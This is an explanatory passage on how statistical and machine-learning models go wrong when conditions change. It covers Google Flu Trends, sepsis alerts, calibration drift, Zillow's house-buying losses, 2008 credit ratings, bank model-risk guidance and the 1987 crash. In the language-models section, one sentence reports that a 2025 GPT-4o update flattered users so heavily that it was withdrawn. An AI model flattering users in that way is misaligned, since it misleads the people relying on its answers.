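The builders were matching 50 million candidate searches to only 1,152 official figures, so some searches were bound to fit by chance or because they, like flu, peaked in winter. The builders had to remove searches about high school basketball by hand. They also held back one season as a test, but it was another ordinary winter, so a search that merely tracked winter would have passed. The model did about as well on that season as on the others, and the builders took this as a sign that the fit was sound.

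In the five years before swine flu reached the United States in spring 2009, the correlation between Google's flu estimates and the CDC's figures was 0.91. In the first wave of the pandemic, it fell to 0.29. Searches for complications of flu, including a common misspelling of "pneumonia", made up 42% of the search volume in the model, and searches for flu symptoms only 8%. During the pandemic, people searched for pneumonia and bronchitis less than the amount of illness would have suggested. Cook and colleagues add that people with mild symptoms may have gone to the doctor more readily, which would also have changed what the CDC's figures measured.

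Google refitted the model that September, using data from the first wave and about 160 terms, most of them more directly related to flu. The new version followed the autumn wave fairly well but later erred in the opposite direction. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compares the estimates Google published at the time with the CDC's national figures. In the table, "excess" means flu-like illness above the normal level for the time of year, added up over the outbreak.

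| Outbreak | CDC's peak, % of visits | Google's peak, % of visits | Google's excess as a share of the CDC's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 3% |
| Autumn 2009 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 74% |
| Winter 2012–13 | 6.1 | 10.6 | 268% |

In 2012–13 the model also put the start of the epidemic eight weeks too early and its peak three weeks too late.

Google Flu Trends had begun overestimating flu before that winter. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues report in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* that its estimate was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. It also did worse than a forecast that used no search data, only CDC figures at least two weeks old and the usual seasonal pattern. That forecast was off by 0.31 percentage points on average, compared with 0.49 for Google Flu Trends. A forecast that combined the two was off by 0.23.

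Google's engineers blamed the overestimates on press coverage, which they thought had made worried people search for flu. Lazer and colleagues doubted this, because the estimates were already about 65% too high at the start of 2012, and the scares over bird flu and swine flu had not pushed them up in the same way. They suspected changes to Google's search engine. In 2011 Google had started suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it started listing possible diagnoses for people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Either change could have produced more flu searches from the same number of sick people. The timing fits this explanation better, but outsiders could not test it properly because Google never published the list of search terms behind the estimates.

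For the 2013–14 season, Google damped the spikes that coincided with press coverage and changed its fitting method. The estimates came down but were still too high in 23 of 31 weeks. In *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, Google engineer Stefansen (2014) explained that the company had until then refitted the model once a year and not changed it during the season. The next version would use the CDC's figures as they arrived. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015 without giving a reason.

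*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) found that this last version was not much better, but still defends the project. The CDC's first figures for a week are also incomplete, and the agency keeps revising them. Outside 2012–13, Google's mean squared error was 2.5 times that of these first figures, but its estimates were available about a week sooner. Correcting each estimate with the previous three weeks of CDC and Google data cut the error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13, bringing it below that of the CDC's first figures. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* (Preis and Moat, 2014) likewise found that adding Google's data to past CDC figures cut the error on new weeks by 16% to 53%.

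Searches did contain useful information about flu, as the critics' combined forecast had also indicated, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Google's mistake was to keep the relation between searches and flu fixed for a year at a time, even though official figures that would have revealed the error came out every week.

### Sepsis alerts in the first COVID-19 wave

Conditions in hospitals changed much more suddenly in early 2020. Many American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-records company Epic, to score patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, collected its scores from four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They aligned the data by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per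 patient per day.

| | Three weeks before the first case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital each day | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts each day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Part of this was a change in *P*(*x*). The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of their healthier patients were gone. But even if none of the missing patients would have had an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14%. The number of alerts also rose by 43%, so there must have been more patients with high scores, many of whom presumably had COVID-19.

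Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so we can't tell from their study whether the model had become worse. The new alerts may often have correctly identified patients in danger. Even so, many hospitals had designed their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infections, and COVID-19 is viral. Even correct alerts are a problem when there are more than nurses can answer. The University of Michigan, where researchers separately tested the model's accuracy, paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many.

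### Slow loss of calibration

Most models go out of date less noticeably than this. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes a study in which Davis and colleagues used 2003 admissions to American veterans' hospitals to build several models that predicted sudden kidney damage during a hospital stay. They then tested the models on admissions up to 2012. The AUC stayed at roughly 0.75, but all the models, from simple regression to neural networks, increasingly overestimated the risk. The share of patients with kidney damage had fallen from 7.7% to 6.2%, while the patients had become older and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer.

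Calibration drift, a growing gap between a model's predictions and actual outcomes, can become very large. EuroSCORE is a formula for the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, and researchers checked it against 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% did. The formula had not changed, so the rise in predicted deaths must have come from changes in the recorded facts about patients. Presumably surgeons were accepting riskier ones. Meanwhile, a patient with given risk factors had become much less likely to die. By 2011, a hospital with typical patients and a death rate of 5% would have looked better than expected, although its rate was nearly twice the average.

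### Zillow Offers

Zillow, which runs American property websites, began buying houses in 2018 through a programme called Zillow Offers. It made the owner a cash offer, did some repairs and resold the house. To set the offer, it had to forecast the house's price three to six months later. In the third quarter of 2021, it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). In its results statement, Zillow (2021) cut the value of its unsold homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. It announced the end of the programme in November 2021.

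On a call with analysts, Zillow (2021) blamed its forecasts. It said it had meant to keep its margin within two percentage points of breaking even, but the margin was 5.8% in the second quarter, and it expected a loss of 5 to 7% in the fourth. Its executives explained that the forecasts had been too low early in the year, when house prices were rising unusually fast, and too high in the second half, when prices were rising much more slowly. Such a business can lose money even while prices are rising. In a hypothetical case where prices are rising by 1.5% a month, a forecast that extends this trend gives a gain of about 9% over six months. If growth then slows to 0.5% a month, the gain is only 3%, and the forecast is wrong by about six percentage points, three times what Zillow had allowed itself.

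Zillow's investors give a different account in a lawsuit. In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2022), the US District Court for the Western District of Washington summarised their allegations and let most of the case go ahead, though it has not ruled on whether they are true. The investors say that Zillow was missing its purchase targets and started "Project Ketchup" to catch up with its competitors. Between about June and August 2021, managers allegedly raised offers to an average of 4 to 8% above the prices that its algorithm and analysts had suggested. Zillow also allegedly cut what it paid contractors for repairs, so contractors turned down work and unsold houses piled up. The investors also claim that purchases more than doubled in a single quarter, according to a 2024 order that Zillow (2026) included in its Supreme Court papers. The trial is due in September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger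 v. Zillow Group Inc et al*.

If the allegations are true, the increases alone were large enough to explain a loss of 5 to 7%. The model may still have contributed, because managers may have raised offers in response to forecasts that were too low in the spring, then kept the increases after the market slowed. The mix of houses Zillow bought could also have added to the loss. Only about 10% of serious sellers accepted its offer, and owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. A model that was right on average for all the houses it valued could therefore still have been too high for the ones Zillow bought. The public evidence doesn't show how much each factor contributed, but it is enough to make Zillow a poor example of an algorithm failing by itself.

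### Monitoring and refitting

The standard remedy is to keep checking a model after release and to update it when its performance drops. A change in *P*(*x*) is easier to detect because staff can compare this week's cases with the original data immediately, whereas they have to wait for outcomes to detect a change in *P*(*y*|*x*).

Hospitals also have to monitor calibration, not only the AUC. *Validation is not enough* (2026) reports that, in clinical AI systems already in use, calibration got worse sooner than the AUC did, and by more. A hospital that tracked only the AUC would have seen little wrong. The loss of calibration was more closely associated with missing inputs and late data than with changes in the patients. Hospitals can count missing inputs every day and use them as an early warning, although this association doesn't prove that fixing the data would fix the model.

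The lightest repair is recalibration, which keeps the model and adjusts its output:

new log odds = *a* + *b* × old log odds

Only *a* and *b* have to be estimated from recent cases. The builders can also change the weights, add new facts or refit the whole model. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* gives the example of QRISK, a British formula for the risk of heart disease, which its developers update every year. But *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* warns that a model refitted only on new data may fit chance patterns in a small sample. At EuroSCORE's 2011 death rate, 1,000 operations include about 28 deaths, which is enough for a rough recalibration but few for estimating a dozen or more weights.

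Refitting a model also fails when outcomes arrive too late. Zillow learned whether a forecast was right only when it sold the house. In its last full quarter of buying, it bought three houses for every one it sold, so untested forecasts accumulated much faster than evidence about them. A mortgage lender may wait years to find out which borrowers default.

Using a model can also spoil the new data. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* makes this point about T-MACS, a formula that emergency doctors use for patients with suspected heart attacks. Suppose that 30 of every 100 patients with a certain test result would get worse without treatment. A model flags all 100, doctors treat them, and only ten get worse. Refitting the model on these records gives a risk of 10%, and if that is below the threshold for an alert, later patients with the same result may go untreated.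 Correcting for this would require records of who was treated because of an alert, and even then it is hard to work out what would have happened without the alert.

### Language models

A language model's built-in knowledge stops at the date of its latest training text. If regulators withdraw a drug after that date, the model may keep recommending it, much as MYCIN would have kept recommending older antibiotics. The model may also repeat advice that was replaced before the cutoff, because guidance that stood for twenty years appears in far more of the training text than its recent replacement. Many products now let the model search the web, which helps a good deal, but only if the model searches when necessary and relies on a current page.

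When organisations use a vendor's model over the internet, the model can change while their cases stay the same. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so heavily that the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI said the results of its tests before the release, including a trial with a small share of users, had looked good. Vendors also offer dated versions that they promise not to change, but they eventually retire these, so customers can only postpone the change.

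A customer can protect itself by keeping a set of past cases and rerunning them on each new version of the model. This catches changes in the model's behaviour if the cases cover that behaviour. It misses changes in the customer's own work because the saved cases get older too, so someone has to keep adding recent cases and checking what the right answers are now.

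## Credit models in the 2008 financial crisis

Wrong assumptions about American house prices helped cost Citigroup, Merrill Lynch, UBS and the insurer AIG a total of about $115 billion in the financial crisis of 2007–08, based on figures quoted in *A device for being able to book P&L* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014). The losses came from securities backed largely by mortgages. Many of these securities had the top grade from the rating agencies, whose models suffered from distribution shift because their data came from years when house prices rose. The losses were so large partly because the securities' design magnified small errors in the models, and partly because people who understood the models built securities to exploit them.

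### Pooling and tranching

A rating agency grades a bond by how likely the borrower is to default, or fail to pay. AAA is the best grade, and BBB− is the lowest "investment grade" rating. Many investment managers are allowed to buy little or nothing rated below that. The agencies gave AAA to fewer than 1% of corporate bonds, but to about 60% of the securities that banks made by combining other debts. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) uses two bonds to explain how banks made safe-looking securities out of risky ones.

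Suppose each bond has a 10% chance of paying nothing and otherwise pays $1. A bank puts both bonds into a pool and sells two claims on it, known as tranches. The junior tranche takes the first $1 of losses, so it pays only if both bonds pay. The senior tranche pays unless both default. If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche fails with probability 10% × 10% = 1%, and the junior one with probability 19%. If the bonds always default together, the senior tranche fails 10% of the time and is no safer than either bond. In general,

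probability that the senior tranche fails = *p*² + *r* *p*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is each bond's chance of default and *r* is the correlation between the two defaults. With an *r* of only 0.2, the senior tranche fails 2.8% of the time, nearly three times as often as it would if the defaults were independent.

Pooling more bonds increases the share of the money in safer claims. If three bonds default independently and the pool is split into three tranches, the tranches fail 27.1%, 2.8% and 0.1% of the time. Two-thirds of the money is then in claims that are safer than any of the bonds.

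Such a security is called a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. Banks could also pool the riskier tranches of several CDOs and divide the pool again, creating a "CDO-squared". In the two-bond example, the junior tranche fails 19% of the time. If two such tranches from separate pairs of bonds are pooled, the new senior tranche fails only if both of them do. If defaults are independent, the probability of this is 19% × 19% = 3.6%, so the new tranche looks much safer than the original bonds. But if all four bonds default together, it fails 10% of the time, the same as the bonds and every other tranche.

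### The Gaussian copula

A real pool might contain 100 bonds or several thousand mortgages, and nobody can estimate a separate correlation for every pair. The usual solution was a model called the Gaussian copula, which in its simplest form has a single number for correlation. Each borrower *i* gets a score for financial health:

*X*ᵢ = √ρ · *M* + √(1 − ρ) · *Z*ᵢ

*M* is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and *Z*ᵢ is the borrower's own luck. *M* and *Z*ᵢ are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), so *X*ᵢ has that distribution too. The number ρ is the correlation between the scores of any two borrowers. A borrower whose probability of default is *p* defaults if *X*ᵢ falls below Φ⁻¹(*p*), the value a standard normal variable falls below with probability *p*. For a 5% chance of default, that threshold is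 −1.64.

Once we fix *M*, only luck separates the borrowers, and in a large pool the share that defaults is very close to

Φ( (Φ⁻¹(*p*) − √ρ · *M*) / √(1 − ρ) )

where Φ is the normal distribution function. The table gives this share for *p* = 5%. A year as bad as *M* = −2, or worse, comes about once in 44 years.

| State of the economy | Defaults if ρ = 0.2 | Defaults if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Good year (*M* = 1) | 1.0% | 0.04% |
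| Average year (*M* = 0) | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| Bad year (*M* = −2) | 20% | 37% |

Both pools have a long-run default rate of 5%. The higher correlation makes the bad year far worse but the good and average years better. An analyst who had records only from good and average years would therefore mistake the more dangerous pool for the safer one.

The correlation between borrowers' scores, ρ, is higher than *r*, the correlation between the defaults themselves. Two borrowers' scores can rise and fall together quite closely without both dropping below the threshold. At *p* = 5%, a ρ of 0.2 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.06, and a ρ of 0.5 to an *r* of about 0.20. Someone who confused ρ with *r* and entered a measured default correlation of 0.06 as ρ would predict 12% defaults in the bad year, when the right answer is 20%.

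*The Formula That Killed Wall Street* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) traces the model to Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist who developed it between 1987 and 1991 for a firm that wanted banks to swap loans. He had almost no data on how defaults moved together, so he chose the most familiar mathematical form. J.P. Morgan used the same structure in its CreditMetrics software in 1997. David X. Li, a statistician who had taught actuarial science, brought the word "copula" to credit modeling. A copula is a function that combines separate probability distributions into a joint one. Actuaries he knew had used copulas to price pensions for married couples, because the death of one spouse makes the death of the other more likely. Li treated a company's default like a death. Vasicek's model covered only whether companies defaulted within a set period, while Li's also covered when.

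### How small errors grew

Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Every bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and a bond that defaulted paid back half its value. They divided each pool into a junior tranche that took losses up to 6% of the pool's value, a middle tranche that took losses between 6% and 12%, and a senior tranche that took the rest. Then they pooled the 40 middle tranches and divided that pool in the same way to make a CDO-squared. They then raised the bonds' default probability to 10% and calculated how much each tranche's expected payoff fell.

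| Tranche | Chance of a loss at 5% | Rating at 5% | Payoff lost at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDO, middle | 2.07% | BBB− | 8% |
| CDO, senior | almost 0 | AAA | 0.01% |
| CDO-squared, middle | almost 0 | AAA | 50% |

The last two tranches had the same rating before the change, but afterward one was almost untouched, while the other had lost half its value and dropped off the bottom of the rating scale. The pool behind the CDO-squared consists entirely of middle tranches, which now lose about 8% on average, and the CDO-squared's own middle tranche absorbs losses between 6% and 12%. Pooling 40 tranches protects investors against bad luck in a few of the pools, but not when the estimate for every pool is wrong in the same direction. Even a default probability of 7.5%, which would have lowered the bonds' own rating only slightly, took the CDO-squared's middle tranche from AAA to BBB−.

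Errors in the correlation had a similar effect. When Coval and colleagues raised it from 0.20 to 0.60, the same tranche lost a quarter of its expected payoff. They call this number the default correlation, but their results fit a model in which 0.20 is √ρ, the weight on *M*, so ρ is only 0.04. The results don't fit an *r* of 0.20 or a ρ of 0.20. With ρ at 0.20, the senior tranche of the ordinary CDO would suffer a loss more than 1% of the time, over ten times as often as an AAA rating allows. This doesn't affect the argument about magnified errors, but a rating is fragile if it depends on which of these three quantities "correlation" refers to.

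CDOs made from other structured securities grew from 2.6% of all CDOs in 1998 to 55% in 2006, when banks issued $350 billion of them. They were usually built from middle tranches of mortgage pools, so a CDO of mortgage securities was in effect a CDO-squared.

### Records from good years

Many of the mortgages were subprime, meaning they were made to borrowers with poor or short credit histories. Lenders made $97 billion of these loans in 1996 and about $600 billion in 2006, when they were 22% of all new American mortgages. Records of subprime defaults began only in the 1990s and covered one mild recession and almost continuously rising house prices. While prices rise, a borrower who can't keep up the payments can usually sell the house or take out a new loan against it, so even a weak borrower seldom defaults. When prices fell, many borrowers owed more than their houses were worth and could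 do neither.

In the copula, *M* was near zero or above during the years these records cover. Data on more borrowers would not have helped much, because a million mortgages observed for ten years give a million draws of *Z* but only about ten of *M*, and it is the draws of *M* that show whether borrowers default together. The same records also made the estimate of *p* too low. Lenders were lending more against each house and checking incomes less, so the newest borrowers were riskier than those in the data.

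Standard & Poor's, one of the three large agencies, filled the gap with judgement. Its 2001 CDO software set the correlation between securities backed by the same type of mortgage at 0.3, the figure it used for two companies in the same industry. That figure was plausible for companies, since a badly run carmaker can fail while its rivals prosper. But in a pool of several thousand mortgages, the bad luck of individual households mostly averages out, so the pool's performance depends largely on the housing market. Two such pools should therefore be much more closely correlated than two carmakers.

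In March 2007 the investment firm First Pacific Advisors telephoned another rating agency, Fitch, to ask what drove its mortgage ratings. Fitch named borrowers' credit scores and the assumption that house prices would keep rising by a few per cent a year, as they had for 50 years. When asked what would happen if prices fell by 1% or 2% a year for a long time, Fitch replied that its models would break down completely, and that with a 2% fall the harm might reach the AA or AAA tranches. People at Fitch therefore knew the limits of its models andoutsiders could learn about them by asking.

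In 2007, the rating agency Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in CDOs backed by mortgages and similar loans, including 14% of those it had first rated AAA. Of 30 such AAA tranches that Merrill Lynch sold that year, 27 were downgraded to junk. An index of BBB-rated mortgage securities from early 2007 fell from 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008.

### CPDOs and value-at-risk

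The constant proportion debt obligation, or CPDO, contained no mortgages but failed in much the same way. It appeared in 2006 with a AAA rating and an interest rate about two percentage points above the rate at which banks lent to each other. It earned the extra interest by selling insurance against defaults by large companies, covering up to 15 times the money investors had put in. If it lost money, it sold more insurance to make up the loss. It stopped selling insurance once it had earned enough to pay everything it had promised.

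Investors were in less danger from company defaults than from a rise in the price of the insurance. When the annual price of five-year insurance rises by one percentage point, the seller loses, on paper, roughly 4.5% of the insured amount. At 15 times leverage, a rise of half a point costs investors about a third of their money. Gordy and Willemann found in *Constant Proportion Debt Obligations* (2012) that the Moody's and Standard & Poor's models gave very low probabilities to the insurance prices of late 2007, although prices had been about as high in 2002. If the models had treated such prices as a realistic possibility, CPDOs would not have earned their high ratings.

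A programming mistake also affected CPDO ratings. As Coval and colleagues recount, Moody's admitted in May 2008 that a bug in one of its models had led it to give AAA ratings to billions of dollars of structured products. These products were CPDOs. In 2012 the Federal Court of Australia held that Standard & Poor's had misled local councils by giving AAA ratings to CPDOs that the councils bought.

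Banks used their own models to measure the risk of everything they held. The standard measure was value-at-risk, the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days, often 1%. If a portfolio's daily returns follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1%, its 99% value-at-risk is 2.33% of its value, and it should lose more than that on two or three of the 250 trading days in a year. If the standard deviation triples in a crisis and nobody updates the model, the portfolio loses more than 2.33% on about 55 days a year. Value-at-risk also doesn't measure how much the bank might lose on those days.

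The *Shareholder Report on UBS's Write-Downs* (2008) gives an unusually frank account of how the bank used such models. UBS calculated value-at-risk from five years of data from a period of growth. It had also bought insurance against the first few per cent of losses on some of its safest CDO tranches. It treated those tranches as fully hedged, so they added nothing to measured risk and did not count towards traders' risk limits. Better data would have improved the value-at-risk estimates, but they would still have missed the risk of these tranches, because the bank had counted it as zero.

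### Why banks kept a model they distrusted

MacKenzie and Spears found little sign that bankers believed in the Gaussian copula, the credit model that *Wired* described in February 2009 as the formula that killed Wall Street. On the *Wired* view, bankers had trusted a model that was too simple for the job. MacKenzie and Spears interviewed 114 people in the business, including 29 quants (financial modellers), and spoke to eight of the quants before the crisis. Five of those eight gave an opinion of the model, and four of the five disliked it, including two who had made important contributions to it. Eight is a small number, but these interviews are better evidence than anything the same people could have said in 2009, because nobody yet had a disaster to explain away.

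Quants complained that they always had to enter a higher correlation into the Gaussian copula model for the most senior tranche of a CDO than for the middle ones. If the model were right, a single correlation would explain the prices of all the tranches, because they depend on the same pool of debt. In May 2005, after Standard & Poor's cut General Motors and Ford to junk, prices moved so far that on some days no correlation would reproduce them. Hedge funds and some banks lost heavily, but the model then came back into general use.

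MacKenzie and Spears explain this by the model's usefulness to people inside a bank, starting with its role in bonuses. Suppose a trader sells a ten-year deal for $100 million and the bank's model values it at $95 million. The trader wants the bank to count the $5 million difference as profit this year, because the bonus depends on it and the trader will probably have left before the deal ends. After the collapse of the energy company Enron, which had booked such profits freely, auditors wanted evidence for the valuation. They accepted correlations calculated from market prices with the copula because it was the standard model. One quant described the main purpose of a model as "a device for being able to book P&L" (profit and loss).

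Risk control worked similarly. A bank's risk managers used the copula to check whether traders had hedged their positions. A trader with a better model would have chosen different hedges. Those hedges would have looked wrong to the risk managers and could have lost money for years while everyone else kept pricing with the copula. Each month, banks sent their valuations of some hypothetical CDOs to a data service, which returned the other banks' valuations. Accountants were satisfied if a bank's valuations were close to the average.

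Traders also used the model to communicate with each other. Two traders who agreed on a complicated deal in the evening could not fix its price, because markets would move overnight, but they could agree on a correlation of, say, 12% and work out the price in the morning. Two banks' programs could still turn the same correlation into slightly different prices. J.P. Morgan tried to get everybody to use one simple version of the model for quoting prices, and rivals spread the claim that the bank's model was inaccurate.

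This explains why a poor model survived, but the departments that MacKenzie and Spears describe did not bring down their banks. Those departments dealt mainly in CDOs of corporate debt, where a billion-dollar loss was painful but survivable. The catastrophic losses came from mortgage CDOs, which other departments usually handled and which quants had hardly modelled. For these, the banks relied on the rating agencies. Each agency had one team for mortgage securities and another for CDOs. The CDO team took the first team's ratings as inputs and applied the method it already used for corporate debt. One firm that ran mortgage CDOs had no correlation model of its own, and a senior manager there gave MacKenzie a blank stare when he asked which one it used.

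MacKenzie and Spears therefore put more weight on the agencies' divided teams, the default rates from good years and the corporate correlations than on the copula. That seems right, because a different formula with the same inputs would have given many of the same ratings, while the copula with a high correlation (ρ) and a realistic default probability (*p*) would have produced far fewer AAA tranches.

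### Ratings above the model's output

Rating agencies did not always follow their models. For 916 CDOs, Griffin and Tang, in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), compared the share of each CDO that a leading agency rated AAA with the share that the agency's main model supported. The agency often allowed more AAA than the model did. This could be reasonable if the agency knew something that the model left out, such as the manager's skill, but such factors explained little of the difference. The adjustments were largest where the model had allowed the least AAA. The CDOs with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades, which suggests that the adjustments did not reflect useful information.

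The banks that issued the securities paid for the ratings. Structured products brought in 44% of Moody's revenue in 2006. Coval and colleagues quote an email that American regulators found, in which an analyst at one agency said that its model missed half the risk of a deal and that the agency would rate a deal even if it were "structured by cows". In 2005, however, a committee of central bankers had concluded that this conflict of interest was no worse than for ordinary bonds, where issuers also pay and AAA remained rare.

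Greed is only part of the explanation. Banks and AIG kept enormous amounts of AAA risk themselves, which would be strange if they knew the securities were bad. Regulators had encouraged them by requiring only half as much capital against AAA securities as against other investment-grade ones, and traders received bonuses long before any losses. Still, many people must have believed the ratings, or at least not thought it their job to check them. The evidence points to a model with bad inputs, a rating agency that raised the results further, and buyers who had stopped doing their own analysis. Any one of these would have caused losses, but the model alone seems unlikely to have caused losses on this scale.

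### How use of the models made them less accurate

The agencies let banks download their rating software, so a bank could test a planned CDO before submitting it. Some also used optimisation programs to find the pool of securities that paid the highest interest and would still get a large AAA tranche. Two of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees had done this, and another worked for a firm that sold software for it.

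Suppose the agency gives two mortgage securities the same rating, but one pays 2% above the benchmark rate and the other 3%. Investors demand the extra percentage point because they think the second is riskier. The rating model treats the two as equal, so the program picks the second every time. Even if the ratings had been right on average across all securities, they would have been too high for the ones that ended up in CDOs. Zillow had a milder version of this problem with the houses it bought, but with CDOs, skilled people were paid to look for the rating errors.

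The loans then got worse. The traditional buyers of risky mortgage tranches had examined the underlying loans carefully, and lenders had to satisfy them. CDO managers, who bought the same tranches for their ratings, crowded these buyers out. Lenders could now sell worse loans, and the abundance of cheap credit pushed house prices up further. When prices fell, households across the country defaulted together. MacKenzie and Spears conclude that people who exploited models with low default rates and low correlations helped to make both very high. No one could have predicted this from historical records, which came from a time when few lenders were making loans to suit the models.

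### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress ordered federal regulators to stop relying on credit ratings in their rules. The main American remedy for the banks' own models was SR 11-7, a guidance letter the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same text. The two regulators told banks to list their models, have people other than the builders test them, compare predictions with outcomes, and give the testers enough authority to force changes. They called this last idea "effective challenge". The quants MacKenzie and Spears described had many technical objections but lacked this authority. It is hard to measure how well the guidance worked because banks' test results and examiners' findings are confidential.

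In April 2026 the regulators replaced this guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, which keeps independent testing, monitoring and effective challenge. It also asks banks to consider risks that several models share, such as a common assumption or data source, which describes the copula's inputs before 2008 fairly well. But it applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it says that supervisors will not criticize banks for failing to follow it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, contrasts the old guidance's focus on the risk of using bad models with the new guidance's focus on the risk of not using models at all.

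SR 26-2 covers only "complex" quantitative methods based on statistical, economic or financial theory. It excludes deterministic rule-based processes with no such theory behind them, so it usually wouldn't cover a program that rejects loan applications by fixed if-then rules. The sore-throat rules show that such programs need testing too. SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which takes actions over many steps, for the stated reason that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must decide for themselves how to control these systems. Older kinds of machine learning remain covered.

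The regulators have since returned to AI several times without making a binding rule. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, promised a request for public information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". On May 1, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, called for a review of whether its guidance on AI was "fit for the future", according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that by June examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine inspections. In September, the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced a joint request for comment on how banks manage outside suppliers. The promised request on AI does not seem to have appeared by early December.

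The fullest document so far is a framework for bank examiners that the OCC (2026) issued on November 4. It mainly covers generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence", following a recent executive order. It suggests that banks judge a system by what could happen if it fails, how much it may do by itself and how closely people watch it, rather than by its sophistication. By this standard, a simple rule-based agent that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This dividing line is more sensible than the one in SR 26-2, which leaves out simple rules however much money depends on them. But the framework sets no enforceable requirements, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out.

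The law firm's summary lists interdependencies as one of the things a bank may assess, and the two-bond example shows why they matter. Suppose a bank has one AI agent review loan files and a second agent check the first, and each misses 10% of the bad loans. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of the bad loans get past both. If both agents run on the same language model and miss the same loans, 10% get past both, so the second check adds nothing. A bank can check for this by giving both agents loans whose outcomes it already knows and counting the bad ones that both miss.

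## Models that changed the behaviour they predicted

Banks made their mortgage models less accurate by using them to decide what to buy. Economists call the general problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that a statistical relation measured under one government policy may disappear under another because people respond to the new policy. The critique describes a kind of distribution shift that a model's users cause themselves.

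Suppose firms hire extra workers when prices rise faster than they expected, because each firm mistakes general inflation for stronger demand for its own product. Unemployment, in per cent, is then

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose inflation has varied around 2% for years, and everybody expects 2%. An economist fits a line to the data and correctly finds that an extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment. The government then raises inflation to 6%, hoping to cut unemployment from 5% to 3%, and succeeds for a while. But once firms come to expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 5% while inflation stays at 6%. More data from the old period would have made the estimate more precise without revealing this problem.

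### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

In the 1980s, American pension funds adopted a strategy called portfolio insurance to limit their losses on shares. A program calculated how much of the fund should be in shares and how much in cash at each level of the market, and no insurer covered the losses. The method came from option theory, which had shown in 1973 how to imitate an option by trading shares and cash.

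In a simple version, the fund picks a floor for its wealth and keeps three times the excess over that floor in shares. A fund with $100 million, all in shares, and a floor of $66.7 million has an excess of $33.3 million, and three times that is the $100 million it already holds in shares. If shares fall by 10%, it has $90 million and an excess of $23.3 million. It should now hold $70 million in shares, so it sells $20 million. As its wealth approaches the floor, its shareholding approaches zero.

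This works for one fund, whose sales barely affect prices. But in October 1987, funds with $60 billion to $90 billion in shares were using such strategies, according to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), usually called the Brady commission. The total had more than quadrupled that year. A typical program required a fund to sell over 20% of its portfolio after a 10% fall, or at least $12 billion across all the funds. Some pension funds had also bought more shares because they expected to be able to sell quickly.

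The market began to fall on Wednesday, October 14, after bad trade figures and a proposal to tax corporate takeovers more heavily. By Friday's close it was down about 10%, and the insurers had sold less than $4 billion of the $12 billion their formulas required. Other traders could work out that more sales were coming, and some sold first. On Monday the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%. That day insurers sold $4 billion of index futures (contracts on the future level of the market), which was over 40% of the volume, not counting trades by market makers, who trade to keep the market going. Three insurers also sold nearly $2 billion of shares. These sales were still a small part of what the formulas required. The task force blamed an "illusion of liquidity", meaning that each investor had counted on buyers who could not have absorbed everyone's sales at once.

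### How much of the crash was portfolio insurance?

Suppose every 1% fall in the market triggers sales that push it down by another *k*%. An initial fall of *f* then grows to

*f* (1 + *k* + *k*² + …) = *f* / (1 − *k*)

provided *k* is below 1. If *k* is 0.5, the insurers double the fall, and if it is 0.02, they hardly matter. Much of the argument about 1987 is in effect an argument about *k*.

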